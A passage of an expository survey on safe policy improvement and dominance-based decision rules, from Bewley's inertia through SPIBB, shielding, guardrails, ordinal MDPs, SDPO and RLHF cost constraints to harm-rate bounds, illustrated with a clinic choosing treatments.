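Inertia can make two clinics with the same beliefs and values act differently. With the third set, a clinic keeps whichever of b and g it already uses. Bewley argues that inertia is consistent with rationality, and that it makes life simpler because people change their plans less often. He accepts that choosing an alternative that one cannot rank against the status quo would be equally rational.

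A clinic may have better reasons to favor its current treatment, such as the cost of retraining staff or a longer record of results. But it can include the cost in its description of outcomes and the record in its set of distributions. Giving b a further advantage for being the default would then count the same reasons twice.

The status quo is also not always clear. In one of Bewley's versions of inertia, it is the plan the person had before an unexpected option appeared. A clinic that had already decided to switch to f next year would then compare any new treatment with that plan, not with continuing to use b.

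More seriously, inertia can miss improvements that hold under every distribution. Suppose there are two states, each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. One proposed change adds 0.3 in the first state and subtracts 0.2 in the second, and another subtracts 0.2 in the first and adds 0.3 in the second. Each is worse than no change under some distributions, so a clinic that considers them one at a time rejects both. Together they would add 0.1 in each state.

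The obvious reply is to evaluate whole plans instead of single changes. Bewley notes that in some problems every plan with inertia is worse than some other plan under every distribution. He proves that this does not happen if, among other conditions, the results of the new options are independent. The two changes in the example depend on the same states, so they don't meet the independence condition.

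Even a single unexpected option can leave a person worse off in expectation than if she had planned for it. In an example of Bewley's, a person borrows now against a future income of either 3 or 5, and she thinks the chance of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3. Her utility in each period is log(1 + x), where x is what she spends. If she ignores the possibility of insurance, borrowing 2 is a reasonable plan. She is then offered insurance that pays her two units if her income is low and takes one unit from her if it is high. She refuses, because the insurance would lower her expected utility if the chance of a low income were 1/6. But if she had planned to borrow slightly more and to buy insurance if offered, her expected utility would have been higher for every probability in her range, however unlikely the offer was.

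Bewley concludes that it was not rational for her to ignore the possibility. His remaining defense is that nobody can plan for everything, and a sensible person with limited foresight might well keep her plans until she sees a clear improvement. This seems fair when a new option comes as a surprise, but not for a clinic that knows new treatments arrive every year.

Inertia is a better reply to the objection that incomplete preferences leave people open to exploitation. Without it, someone who can't rank g and b might exchange g for b, and then b for a slightly worse version of g. Inertia rules out the first exchange. She gives up the status quo only for something she strictly prefers, which then becomes the new status quo. Since strict preference is transitive, a series of such changes can't leave her with something worse than what she started with. If she foresees the whole series of offers,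 some of her successive choices may be intransitive, but Bewley argues that choosing an undominated plan still protects her from a money pump.

This protection depends on using the same set of distributions throughout and allowing no exceptions. A clinic might ignore small predicted losses, especially under distributions it finds less credible. Faro proposed preferences of this kind in 2015, and *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) notes that they are transitive only when they reduce to Bewley's. If the clinic accepted any replacement whose expected utility was at most 0.01 lower under every distribution, twenty successive replacements could lower expected utility by 0.2.

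## Safe policy improvement from limited data

A clinic that compares treatments across a set of probability distributions can build that set from its own records if it has treated patients for years. It can then check whether the records justify a change of policy. Computer scientists study this form of safe policy improvement mainly for sequences of decisions, such as how to treat a chronic illness from one visit to the next.

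### The formal problem

The usual framework is a Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a finite set of situations, such as the possible conditions of a patient at a visit, and a finite set of actions;
- for each situation and action, a probability distribution over the next situation;
- a reward for each situation and action, which is a number between −R_max and R_max;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

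Computer scientists call the situations "states", but a situation describes only the patient's current condition, not everything that is uncertain. The next situation depends only on the current one and the action, not on how the patient got there.

The value of a policy π in a model M, written ρ(π, M), is its expected total discounted reward from the starting situation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

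The clinic knows its baseline policy π_b and has records of what happened under it, but it does not know the true model M*, and it cannot experiment further. It wants a new policy π such that

Pr( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the slack, the loss of value that the clinic will tolerate, and δ is the chance of a larger loss that it will accept. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) explain in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the guarantee matters because the results of a decision in clinical tests or crop management may take years to appear, so a bad policy can stay in use for a long time.

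### Models as states

The clinic can use its records to rule out many models, though not to identify the true one. Suppose 60% of patients improved after a certain treatment and 40% did not. The clinic could keep every model in which the two probabilities differ from these frequencies by at most 0.2 in total, so the chance of improvement lies between 50% and 70%. The margin shrinks as more patients are recorded. With suitable margins for every situation and action, the set of remaining models contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ.

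This makes the problem one of dominance, where the states are the models still compatible with the data and a policy's outcome in each state is its value in that model. The rule then has the same form as Bewley's, and keeping the baseline when no other policy passes is what he calls inertia.

However, only the comparison across models uses dominance. Each value is an expectation, so the clinic needs numerical rewards to calculate it. The slack also depends on numerical rewards because it is an amount of value.

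Here is an example with two compatible models:

| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Smallest gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| New policy | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Cautious policy | 6 | 6 | −4 |

One common test, used in interval dominance, compares the new policy's lowest value across models with the baseline's highest. If the baseline has value 10 in model 1 and 4 in model 2, and the new policy has values 12 and 5, the test rejects the change because 5 is less than 10. It would even reject replacing the baseline with itself, since 4 is less than 10. Comparing the policies within each model instead favors the change, because the new policy is better in both.

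Maximin fails differently, because it chooses the cautious policy for having the best worst case, even though the clinic loses 4 by switching to it if model 1 is true.

### Minimizing regret against the baseline

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, turned the comparison model by model into an optimization problem. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

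max over π of min over M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)],

where M ranges over the compatible models. The baseline itself has a gain of zero, so the solution never has a negative one. Earlier methods either adopted a learned policy as a whole or kept the baseline as a whole. This one can use the learned policy where the model is accurate and the baseline elsewhere.

The best policy may have to randomize. In an example that Petrik and colleagues give, the baseline and two alternatives have these values:

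| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| First alternative | 3 | 1 |
| Second alternative | 2 | 2 |
| Even mixture of the alternatives | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Each alternative weakly dominates the baseline but ties with it in one model, so neither guarantees a positive gain. The mixture gains 0.5 in both models.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues also propose an approximation, which assumes that the clinic knows exactly what happens when it follows the baseline. They argue this is reasonable because the data come from running the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of taking each action in every situation, the assumption removes all the uncertainty, and the method just optimizes against the estimated model. They add that the approximation needs a separate safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this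 test consistently failed in their experiments.

### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues' own method avoids searching through the compatible models. It is called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, and it lets the new policy depart from the baseline only where there are enough data:

1. Count how often each pair of a situation and an action appears in the records.
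2. Estimate a model M̂ from the observed frequencies and average rewards.
3. Choose a threshold N_min, and mark every pair that appears fewer than N_min times as uncertain.
4. For each uncertain pair, give the action the same probability as the baseline does.
5. In each situation, give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that are not uncertain.
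6. Recalculate the estimated values under the new policy, and repeat step 5 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a clinic has used four treatments, b, f, k and g, for patients in a certain condition, in the proportions below. It sets the threshold at 25 patients.

| Treatment | Baseline probability | Patients | Estimated value | Probability under SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 60% | 120 | 0.62 | 0 |
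| f | 20% | 40 | 0.78 | 95% |
| k | 15% | 30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| g | 5% | 10 | 0.55 | 5% |

Treatment g looks worst, but ten patients are too few to judge it, so the new policy keeps using it 5% of the time. Even if all ten had recovered fully, g would stay at 5%.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant in which the new policy may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. In the example, the variant would drop g and give f to everyone. The proof of safety no longer applies, because the clinic would be acting on a poor estimate of g. In their experiments, however, the variant was safer than the version with the proof, and it performed better in most cases.

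Both versions can improve how the baseline uses its actions, but neither can introduce an action that the baseline never takes. If the clinic had always given b, the counts for the other treatments would be zero, and SPIBB would copy the baseline's zero probability for each of them.

### The guarantee and its slack

For n situations and m actions, Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB's policy meets the condition of the formal problem with

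ζ = [4·V_max / (1 − γ)] · √[ (2 / N_min) · log(2·n·m·2ⁿ / δ) ] − [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)].

V_max is an upper bound on the size of any return. The first term allows for errors in the estimated model, and halving it takes four times as many observations. The term in the last brackets is the gain that the estimated model predicts, and it reduces the slack.

The formula gives very loose bounds. An example is a grid with 25 situations and four actions, the size of one of Laroche and colleagues' test problems, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and returns between −1 and 1. No policy can lose more than 2 on this grid. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments, which would make the error term about 181. The clinic would need about 33 million observations of every pair it wants to change to reduce the error term to 0.1.

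Even with a tighter bound, the number of observations required remains in the millions. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give the tightest bound they know of, which Patrick Wienhöft and others published in 2023. For the same grid, it reduces the error term from 181 to about 73, and the number of observations from 33 million to about 13 million.

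In practice, researchers choose the threshold by experiment, and the case for SPIBB depends on how well it performs. Laroche and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times in several environments, generating a new dataset each time. They report that SPIBB beat the existing methods on average and in the worst 1% of runs. This is good evidence that copying the baseline where data are scarce avoids bad mistakes in small simulated problems. But they could identify the worst runs only because they knew the true model. A clinic has one dataset and doesn't know the true model, so it can't check a new policy this way.

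The slack would be a problem even if the bounds were tight, because a policy can meet the condition and still be worse than the baseline by ζ. Like the small losses that don't affect Faro's preferences, the slack adds up over successive changes. The risk of error also adds up, so after ten updates the chance that at least one guarantee has failed could be as high as 10δ.

As a remedy, the clinic could refuse to switch until ζ is negative, which happens when the predicted gain exceeds the error term. The guarantee is then that the new policy improves on the old one. With bounds this loose, the clinic would almost never switch, so researchers have looked for ways to get more from the same data.

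### Sharing data between situations

A clinic may know that some probabilities are equal without knowing their values. For example, if every ward uses the same blood test, its error rate is probably the same in each ward. Engelen and colleagues use this kind of knowledge to pool the counts. An action that appears 20 times in each of ten similar situations then has a count of 200 in each, so fewer pairs fall below the threshold. The proof of SPIBB still applies because pooling only merges repetitions of the same experiment.

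They also remove some actions before looking at any data. If the best possible outcome after an action is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently, no optimal policy takes that action. This test is close to what Li called obvious dominance. It requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.

Engelen and colleagues tested both ideas on five simulated problems, running each experiment with 1,024 random seeds and thresholds of 200 or 1,000. In a grid world and a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling gave the same performance with less than a hundredth of the data. Removing actions reduced the data needed by about as much in a taxi simulation and a version of Pac-Man. It had no effect in the other three problems.

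Pooling also made the worst results worse. In three of the five problems, some runs ended below the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooled counts because one wrong estimate affects many situations at once. Engelen and colleagues reply that a higher threshold reduces the effect and that every loss stayed within the allowed slack. The second reply is weak because bounds of this kind can exceed the largest possible loss, as the grid example shows. With δ = 0.05, the allowed slack was about 2,895 in the taxi problem. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 only reduced the slack from about 41 to 19.

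### Abstaining where good policies disagree

SPIBB falls back on the baseline where there are few observations. But the number of observations needed to tell which treatment is better depends on how much the treatments differ. *Policy Learning with Abstention*, by Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), bases the fallback on whether the data are enough to tell which is better.

They consider single decisions between two treatments, where the records show each patient's characteristics, treatment and outcome. A policy may choose either treatment or abstain, which hands the patient over to a safe default or an expert. Their algorithm has four steps:

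1. Split the data in half, and use the first half to find the policy that appears best.
2. Collect all the policies that do nearly as well on that half.
3. Change each of these so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the apparent best.
4. Choose whichever of the changed policies does best on the second half.

Suppose the clinic is choosing between f and k by age, with b as the default. The policy that looks best gives f to patients under 45 and k to everyone else, but a second policy with a cut-off of 50 does nearly as well. The changed version of the second policy gives f to patients under 45, k to those 50 and over, and b to those in between.

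When a policy abstains, the calculation credits it with the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. For p above zero, Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value falls short of the best non-abstaining policy in the class by at most a constant times

[d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ)] / (p·n·κ²).

In this formula, n is the number of patients, d measures how complex the available policies are, and every patient in the data had a probability of at least κ of getting each treatment. If we ignore the logarithm, having a hundred times as many patients makes this bound a hundred times smaller, but makes the corresponding bound without the bonus only ten times smaller.

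The faster bound therefore depends heavily on the bonus. It describes the clinic's real results only if the default beats a coin toss between the two treatments by at least p. If b is worse than that, some of the value counted in the theorem is fictitious. The theorem also compares the policy with the best one in the class, not with the baseline, although Sawarni and colleagues also use the algorithm to build a method for safe policy improvement.

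### Choosing how many answers to sample

A baseline can also be a language model that a company uses but cannot retrain. One way to improve its answers is best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N answers to each prompt and a separate scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. The baseline is N = 1, where the company uses the model as it is.

A larger N always raises the expected score, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They stored answers from three language models, 512 to each of 1,319 problems. As N grew, the average score kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose to a peak and then fell.

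The company therefore has to estimate the true quality for each N, and it may have only one past answer and one reward for each prompt. Schweisthal and colleagues weight each past answer by how many times as likely best-of-N sampling makes it. This weight is about N·F^(N−1) for an answer that scores higher than a fraction F of the answers the model would give to the same prompt. The company can estimate F by drawing more answers from the model. At N = 16, a median answer gets a weight of about 0.0005, and one at the 99th percentile gets about 14, so the estimate for a large N depends on a few top answers and is noisy. To reduce the noise, the method combines the weights with a statistical model that predicts the reward.

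For each candidate N, the safe rule calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over N = 1, then chooses the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, the company keeps N = 1. The rule bounds the improvement itself, so it avoids the mistake of comparing separate bounds for the old and new policies.

The bounds also have to hold for all the candidates at once. If a company tested 20 useless changes independently, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one passing would be 64%. Schweisthal and colleagues allow for this and prove that the rule avoids harm with high probability as the amount of data grows without limit. Such asymptotic guarantees permit much tighter bounds than SPIBB's, but they hold only approximately for any real dataset. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) give one version of their method with a guarantee for every sample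 size and another with an asymptotic guarantee like Schweisthal and colleagues'. They say the second does better in practice.

### When the average hides the harm

With the clinic's probabilities and utilities, treatment g has a higher expected utility than b, so given enough data on both, SPIBB would replace b with g despite the serious complications. "Safe" in safe policy improvement refers only to the expected return, so gains for some patients can offset complications in others. The clinic could give complications a much lower utility, but it would have to decide exactly how much lower.

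Another option is to limit the harmful outcome directly. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield to SPIBB that blocks actions too likely to lead to an unsafe situation. The clinic first has to list the unsafe situations, the target situations and the possible transitions. The method uses the data to put an interval around the probability of each transition. For each action, it then calculates the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe situation, assuming the worst probabilities in those intervals. If this chance is too low, the shield blocks the action, even when the baseline uses it.

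Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four simulated problems, with thresholds between 3 and 7. The shielded methods did better with small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, but the difference mostly disappeared with large ones. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 situations, the worst 1% of shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

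Their intervals are wide when data are scarce. For an action with N observations, the margin on each side is √[log(2/δ_T) / (2N)], where δ_T is the error probability allowed for one transition. One of their test problems has 50 situations, with four actions in each and four possible results of each action, so the total error probability of 0.1 is split evenly among 800 transitions. Three observations then give a margin of about 1.27, which is too wide to rule out any probability, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 484 observations. For a rarely tried action, the shield relies almost entirely on the list of unsafe situations and the possible transitions. That information may be very useful, but a clinic does not always have it.

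With the shield, SPIBB's guarantee applies relative to the shielded baseline, which may have a lower value than the policy the clinic uses. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a slightly risky action can mean giving up a high reward.

Cho and colleagues look for a policy that improves a main goal while keeping each of several "guardrail" outcomes at or above a chosen fraction of its baseline level, with a high probability that all the guardrails hold together. Their method limits how much any single record can affect the choice of policy, so it can use all the data both to choose a policy and to test it. On data from a technology company that wanted to personalize its text messages, the method found acceptable policies up to 300% more often than other methods with the same guarantees.

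Guardrails can even remove the need for utilities. The clinic could use one for each level of its ranking: the share of patients with a full recovery, with at least a slow recovery, and with at least lasting symptoms. A policy that does at least as well as b on all three meets the condition for stochastic dominance, and the guardrails limit the chance of wrongly accepting a policy that doesn't to a set level. But treatments f and b give the same share of patients at least a slow recovery, and no finite sample can show with confidence that f's share isn't slightly lower. To adopt f, the clinic would have to tolerate a small loss on each guardrail.

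A limit on average harm can also apply without any comparison of values. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) mixes a safe policy with a new one that has been optimized but not tested. The method uses data from the safe policy to decide how far the mixture can move towards the new policy before its expected loss might exceed a chosen limit. The guarantee holds for finite samples and does not require a correct model of the environment. The paper applies the method to answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect next, and designing biological molecules. In molecule design, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the optimizer wasted fewer trials on infeasible molecules.

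All these limits apply to averages over patients or decisions. Treatment k would pass the clinic's three guardrails with the same small tolerance as f, but would be worse than b for the quarter of patients with variant s2.

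## Policy improvement from rankings, and harm in individual cases

Most methods of safe policy improvement protect a policy's expected return, so a clinic that uses them must first put a number on every reward. Other methods need only a ranking of the outcomes. These can guarantee better chances of good outcomes, but they don't show how many patients would do worse under the new policy than under the old one.

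### Decision processes with ranked rewards

Early work studied sequential decisions without assigning numerical values to outcomes. *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* assumes only that the decision maker has a preference order over outcomes. It extends a model by Mitten from a limited to an unlimited number of decisions, and shows that the usual procedures for improving a policy still lead to better policies.

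In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) studies agents who know the probabilities but can only rank the rewards. He shows that, as with single acts, two sets of reward values that rank the rewards the same way can favor different policies. For example, in the first of two situations, action a gives a small reward and keeps the agent there. Action b gives a big reward, but half the time it leads to the second situation, where the agent gets nothing for one step and then returns. With a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for big, small and nothing, always choosing b is worth 3.2 and always choosing a is worth 2. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, b is worth 16 and a is worth 18.

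Weng therefore describes a policy by a list of how often it produces each level of reward, with later rewards discounted. Stochastic dominance can compare two lists, but it leaves many pairs unranked. To rank them all, he adds a reference point, another list of frequencies, which can come from a single reward level, a past course of events or a policy already in use. When no reward is worse than neutral, a neutral reward is worth zero, and any other reward is worth the probability that it is at least as good as one drawn at random from the reference. He proves that every ranking of the lists that satisfies five axioms comes from some reference point. The agent can then find the best policy with standard methods.

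A clinic might hope to find improvements by using its baseline b as the reference. Since b gives a slow recovery (B) 75% of the time and lasting symptoms (C) 25% of the time, a full recovery (A) and a slow one are each worth 1, lasting symptoms are worth 0.25 and a serious complication (D) is worth 0. Treatments b, f and k then all score 0.8125, and g scores 0.75. Treatment f gets no extra credit for full recoveries over slow ones because b never produces a full recovery. Weng's version for rewards that are never better than neutral counts only results strictly better than the reference's. It gives 0.75 to g, 0.5625 to f and k, and 0.1875 to b, so g comes first despite its complications.

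He also considers comparing two policies directly, by which would more often give the higher reward if we drew one reward from each. Suppose there are five levels of reward. Policy A gives the second-best level 51% of the time and the worst 49% of the time. Policy B always gives the middle level. Policy C gives the best level 49% of the time and the fourth-best 51% of the time. A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A about 74% of the time. The earlier cycles under likely dominance depended on how the states linked the acts' outcomes, but this cycle arises even when the draws are independent.

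Weng's later *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* added a rule based on quantiles, such as the median reward. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues developed preference-based policy iteration around 2011, which instead learns from comparisons of whole sequences of events. It simulates what follows each action in a situation, compares the results in pairs, and trains a program to rank the actions. The new policy takes the top-ranked action, and the process repeats. If the program learns only which action wins more often, it ignores the size of losses, as the likely dominance rule does.

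### Moving probability only where every ranker agrees

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce outputs that those people would rank higher. RLHF usually treats everyone as having the same reward function, so a majority's preferences can override a minority's.

Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, look for a policy that improves on the current one for every ranker. They require it to stochastically dominate the current policy on each person's ranking, whatever reward function lies behind that ranking. Their method, SDPO, uses the fact that moving probability from one output to another preserves dominance if every ranker places the second at least as high as the first.

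Suppose a robot takes each of four routes with probability 25%, and two people, Ana and Ben, rank the routes.

| Route | Ana's rank | Ben's rank | Initial probability | If Ana goes first | If Ben goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Right | 3 | 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 25% | 0 | 0 |

SDPO takes the rankers in a random order. For each person, it moves probability to their favorite route from every route that all the rankers place below it. Ana's favorite is the left route, and only the detour is below it in both rankings. If she goes first, the detour's 25% moves to the left route. There is then no probability to move to Ben's favorite, but he is better off too, because he prefers the left route to the detour. The method repeats this for different orders to get target probabilities, then trains the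 policy towards them.

Always taking the middle route raises the average rank for both people, but it reduces Ana's chance of getting her favorite route from 25% to zero. If she cares mainly about getting her favorite, the change makes her worse off, so it does not pass the test.

The rule can also miss acceptable changes. Taking the left and right routes half the time each would dominate the initial policy for both people. But this change moves probability from the middle route to an outer route, which either Ana or Ben ranks below the middle one. The gain from avoiding the detour makes up for this loss, but the rule checks one move at a time, so it can't offset one against the other.

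In a comparison of two outputs, each ranker corresponds to a state in state-by-state dominance. Agreement among all the rankers therefore becomes rare as their number grows, unless their rankings are very similar, as they may be when some outputs are plainly bad.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO in Point Bot, a simulation in which a robot crosses a flat space to reach a goal. Both rankers preferred short paths, but only one wanted to avoid certain gray regions. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both preferences. One competing method (RM) trained the policy on a weighted mix of the rankers' true rewards. The other, self-play preference optimization (SPO), used comparisons between the policy's own attempts.

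| Measure | RM | SPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward change, ranker 1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Reward change, ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
| Change in an equal mix of both rewards | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Dominance rate, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dominance rate, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Pairwise win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Pairwise win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

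The reward changes are in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. To get the dominance rate, Farajzadeh and colleagues took 100 paths from each policy and counted how many they could pair up so that the ranker preferred the new policy's path in each pair. The pairwise win rate is how often a ranker prefers a random path from the new policy to a random one from the initial policy.

Only SDPO helped both rankers, but SPO improved the equal mix of rewards much more. SDPO's new paths also lost about 30% of random comparisons, even though its dominance rates were close to 100%. This is possible because dominance requires only that some pairing favors the new policy.

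This is a small test, with two rankers in a toy environment and no reported variation between runs. In addition, the dominance guarantee applies to the target probabilities, which the trained policy only approximates. The method grew out of work on imitation. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) matches an imitator's behavior with demonstrations and aims for dominance across a range of reward functions, so that the imitator learns distinct styles of behavior instead of averaging them.

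### When the right order is enough

If everyone shares one true reward function, a developer can learn a reward model from people's comparisons and optimize the policy against it. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that the reward model's numbers can be wrong as long as their order is right. They consider the usual RLHF objective, which maximizes the learned reward r minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Its solution gives each answer a the probability

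π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem says that this policy has a strictly higher expected true reward than the reference policy, provided that

- whenever one answer is truly better than another, the learned reward is also higher;
- the reference policy gives every answer some probability;
- at least two answers differ in true reward.

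The formula multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(a)/β)/Z, which is larger for better answers. Probability therefore moves only from worse answers to better ones, so the new policy stochastically dominates the reference policy.

Suppose a reference model gives a bad answer 50% of the time, a fair one 30% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, and β is 1. If the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the new probabilities are 18%, 29% and 53%. If they are 0, 1 and 1.1, the new probabilities are 26%, 43% and 31%. Both policies improve on the reference by different amounts. But if the learned rewards are 1, 0 and 1.1, so that the bad answer ranks above the fair one, the chance of at least a fair answer falls from 50% to 40%.

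To learn the right order, Nishimori and colleagues assume that people prefer the truly better answer more than half the time in every pair, that the data cover every pair, and that the amount of data is unlimited. Some of the recorded preferences can be wrong. They use a symmetric loss, which is a function ℓ with ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for some constant K. If a fraction ε of the labels have been flipped, the expected loss for a pair is

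(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(z) + εK.

As long as ε is below one half, the same reward model minimizes the loss with and without the errors.

Their experiments suggest that a perfect ranking is hard to learn. In one, they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to give larger digits higher rewards. With no flipped labels, the best symmetric loss ordered 92.2% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 89.8% for the standard logistic loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the figures were 70.8% and 58.3%. None of these reward models met the theorem's condition. The theorem also has no version for finite data, so it explains why training on rankings can work but does not certify any particular policy.

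### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns a reward for helpfulness and a separate score for harmfulness. It then maximizes the reward while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit. The average can also be below the limit when a few answers are very harmful.

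*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of the whole distribution of costs. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) had already used stochastic dominance to train language models, but applied it to rewards. The 2026 method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new policy and of a reference policy from lowest to highest, pairs them by rank, and adds up the gaps wherever the reference policy's cost is higher. Training must keep this sum above a chosen level κ.

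This constraint is weaker than dominance because it ignores the gaps that favor the reference policy. Suppose every answer from the reference policy has a cost of 10, while the new policy has a cost of 0 for 95% of answers and 500 for the rest. The gaps that favor the new policy add up to 9.5, so it meets the constraint with κ = 9, yet its average cost is 25. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the gaps favoring the reference policy to be zero. They say these gaps are typically zero, or close to it, by the end of training.

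RAD can also weight some parts of the distribution more heavily than others. For example, putting all the weight on the highest costs targets the average cost of the worst answers. The gaps and weights depend on the sizes of the costs, so they can't be calculated from a ranking of answers alone.

Chittepu and colleagues used RAD to train seven versions of a small language model, each with a different set of weights on the cost quantiles. The learned cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. For RAD, it classified 97% as safe when the weight was on the worst costs, 92% with equal weights, and 88% with the weight near a single quantile. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models gave a higher share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, but this is true of five of the seven versions.

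The cost model's scores also tend to be too favorable, because training used the cost model as its target. When another language model judged responses to harmful prompts from a separate benchmark, one version that emphasized high costs beat Safe RLHF on 28% of prompts and lost on 20%. The version with equal weights won on 38% and lost on 40%. The evidence therefore supports emphasizing the worst costs more than it supports dominance constraints in general.

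### The harm rate and its bounds

Even if a new policy stochastically dominates the baseline, it may be worse for many individuals. The harm rate is the probability that the new policy gives a worse outcome than the baseline would have given in the same case, which is the probability of the states in which the new policy does worse. Likely dominance, by contrast, compares the likelihood of these states with that of the states in which the new policy does better.

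In the clinic, the harm rate relative to b is 0 for f, which is never worse than b. It is 0.25 for both k, which is worse in s2, and g, which is worse in s3. Ignoring states with zero probability, an option dominates the baseline state by state exactly when its harm rate is zero and it has some chance of doing better.

The clinic can calculate these rates because it knows what each treatment does for each variant. A trial that gives each patient one treatment would show only how often each outcome occurs:

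| Treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| f | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| k | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| g | 75% | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Treatments f and k have identical results, so no such trial could show that k harms a quarter of patients and f harms nobody. The frequencies still limit the harm rate. Since b never gives a full recovery, k can do worse than b only for the 25% of patients who have lasting symptoms under k. The harm rate is 0.25 if all of them would have had a slow recovery under b, and 0 if all of them would have had lasting symptoms under b too. For g, the frequencies determine that the harm rate is exactly 0.25, because a complication is worse than anything b can cause.

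For a new option f and baseline b in general, the bounds are:

max over x of [p(b ≥ x) − p(f ≥ x)] ≤ harm rate ≤ min over x of [p(f < x) + p(b > x)],

where x ranges over the outcome levels.

1. If b reaches level x and f does not, f is worse. This happens with probability at least p(b ≥ x) − p(f ≥ x), which gives the lower bound.
2. If f is worse than b, then either f falls below x or b is above x. Otherwise f would give at least x and b at most x. This gives the upper bound.

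Strassen's theorem on pairing outcomes implies that the frequencies alone cannot narrow these bounds. The lower bound is zero exactly when f is at least as likely as b to reach every level. Stochastic dominance therefore means that the data are consistent with harming nobody, but it does not rule out harming almost everyone. In the earlier example with a hundred states, where the dominant act was worse in 99 of them, the upper bound is 99%.

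Some kinds of information about patients can narrow the bounds. A test for s1 would not narrow them for k, because all the possible harm is among the other patients, and for them k and b each give a slow recovery half the time. A test that distinguished s2 from s3 would determine the harm rate exactly.

### Penalizing harm during learning

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) include the harm rate in the objective used to choose a policy. In their opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but it harms patients half the time on average. Surgery at the first point and medication at the second gives a total of 29 and a harm rate of a quarter.

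Their method first estimates the harm rate of each action relative to a reference action and subtracts β times this rate from the recorded outcome. It then applies a standard learning algorithm to the adjusted outcomes. A larger β makes the policy more cautious. In the clinic, with the correct harm rates and the usual utilities, treatment k would beat b for β below 0.6, g would beat b for β below 0.5, and f would beat b for any β.

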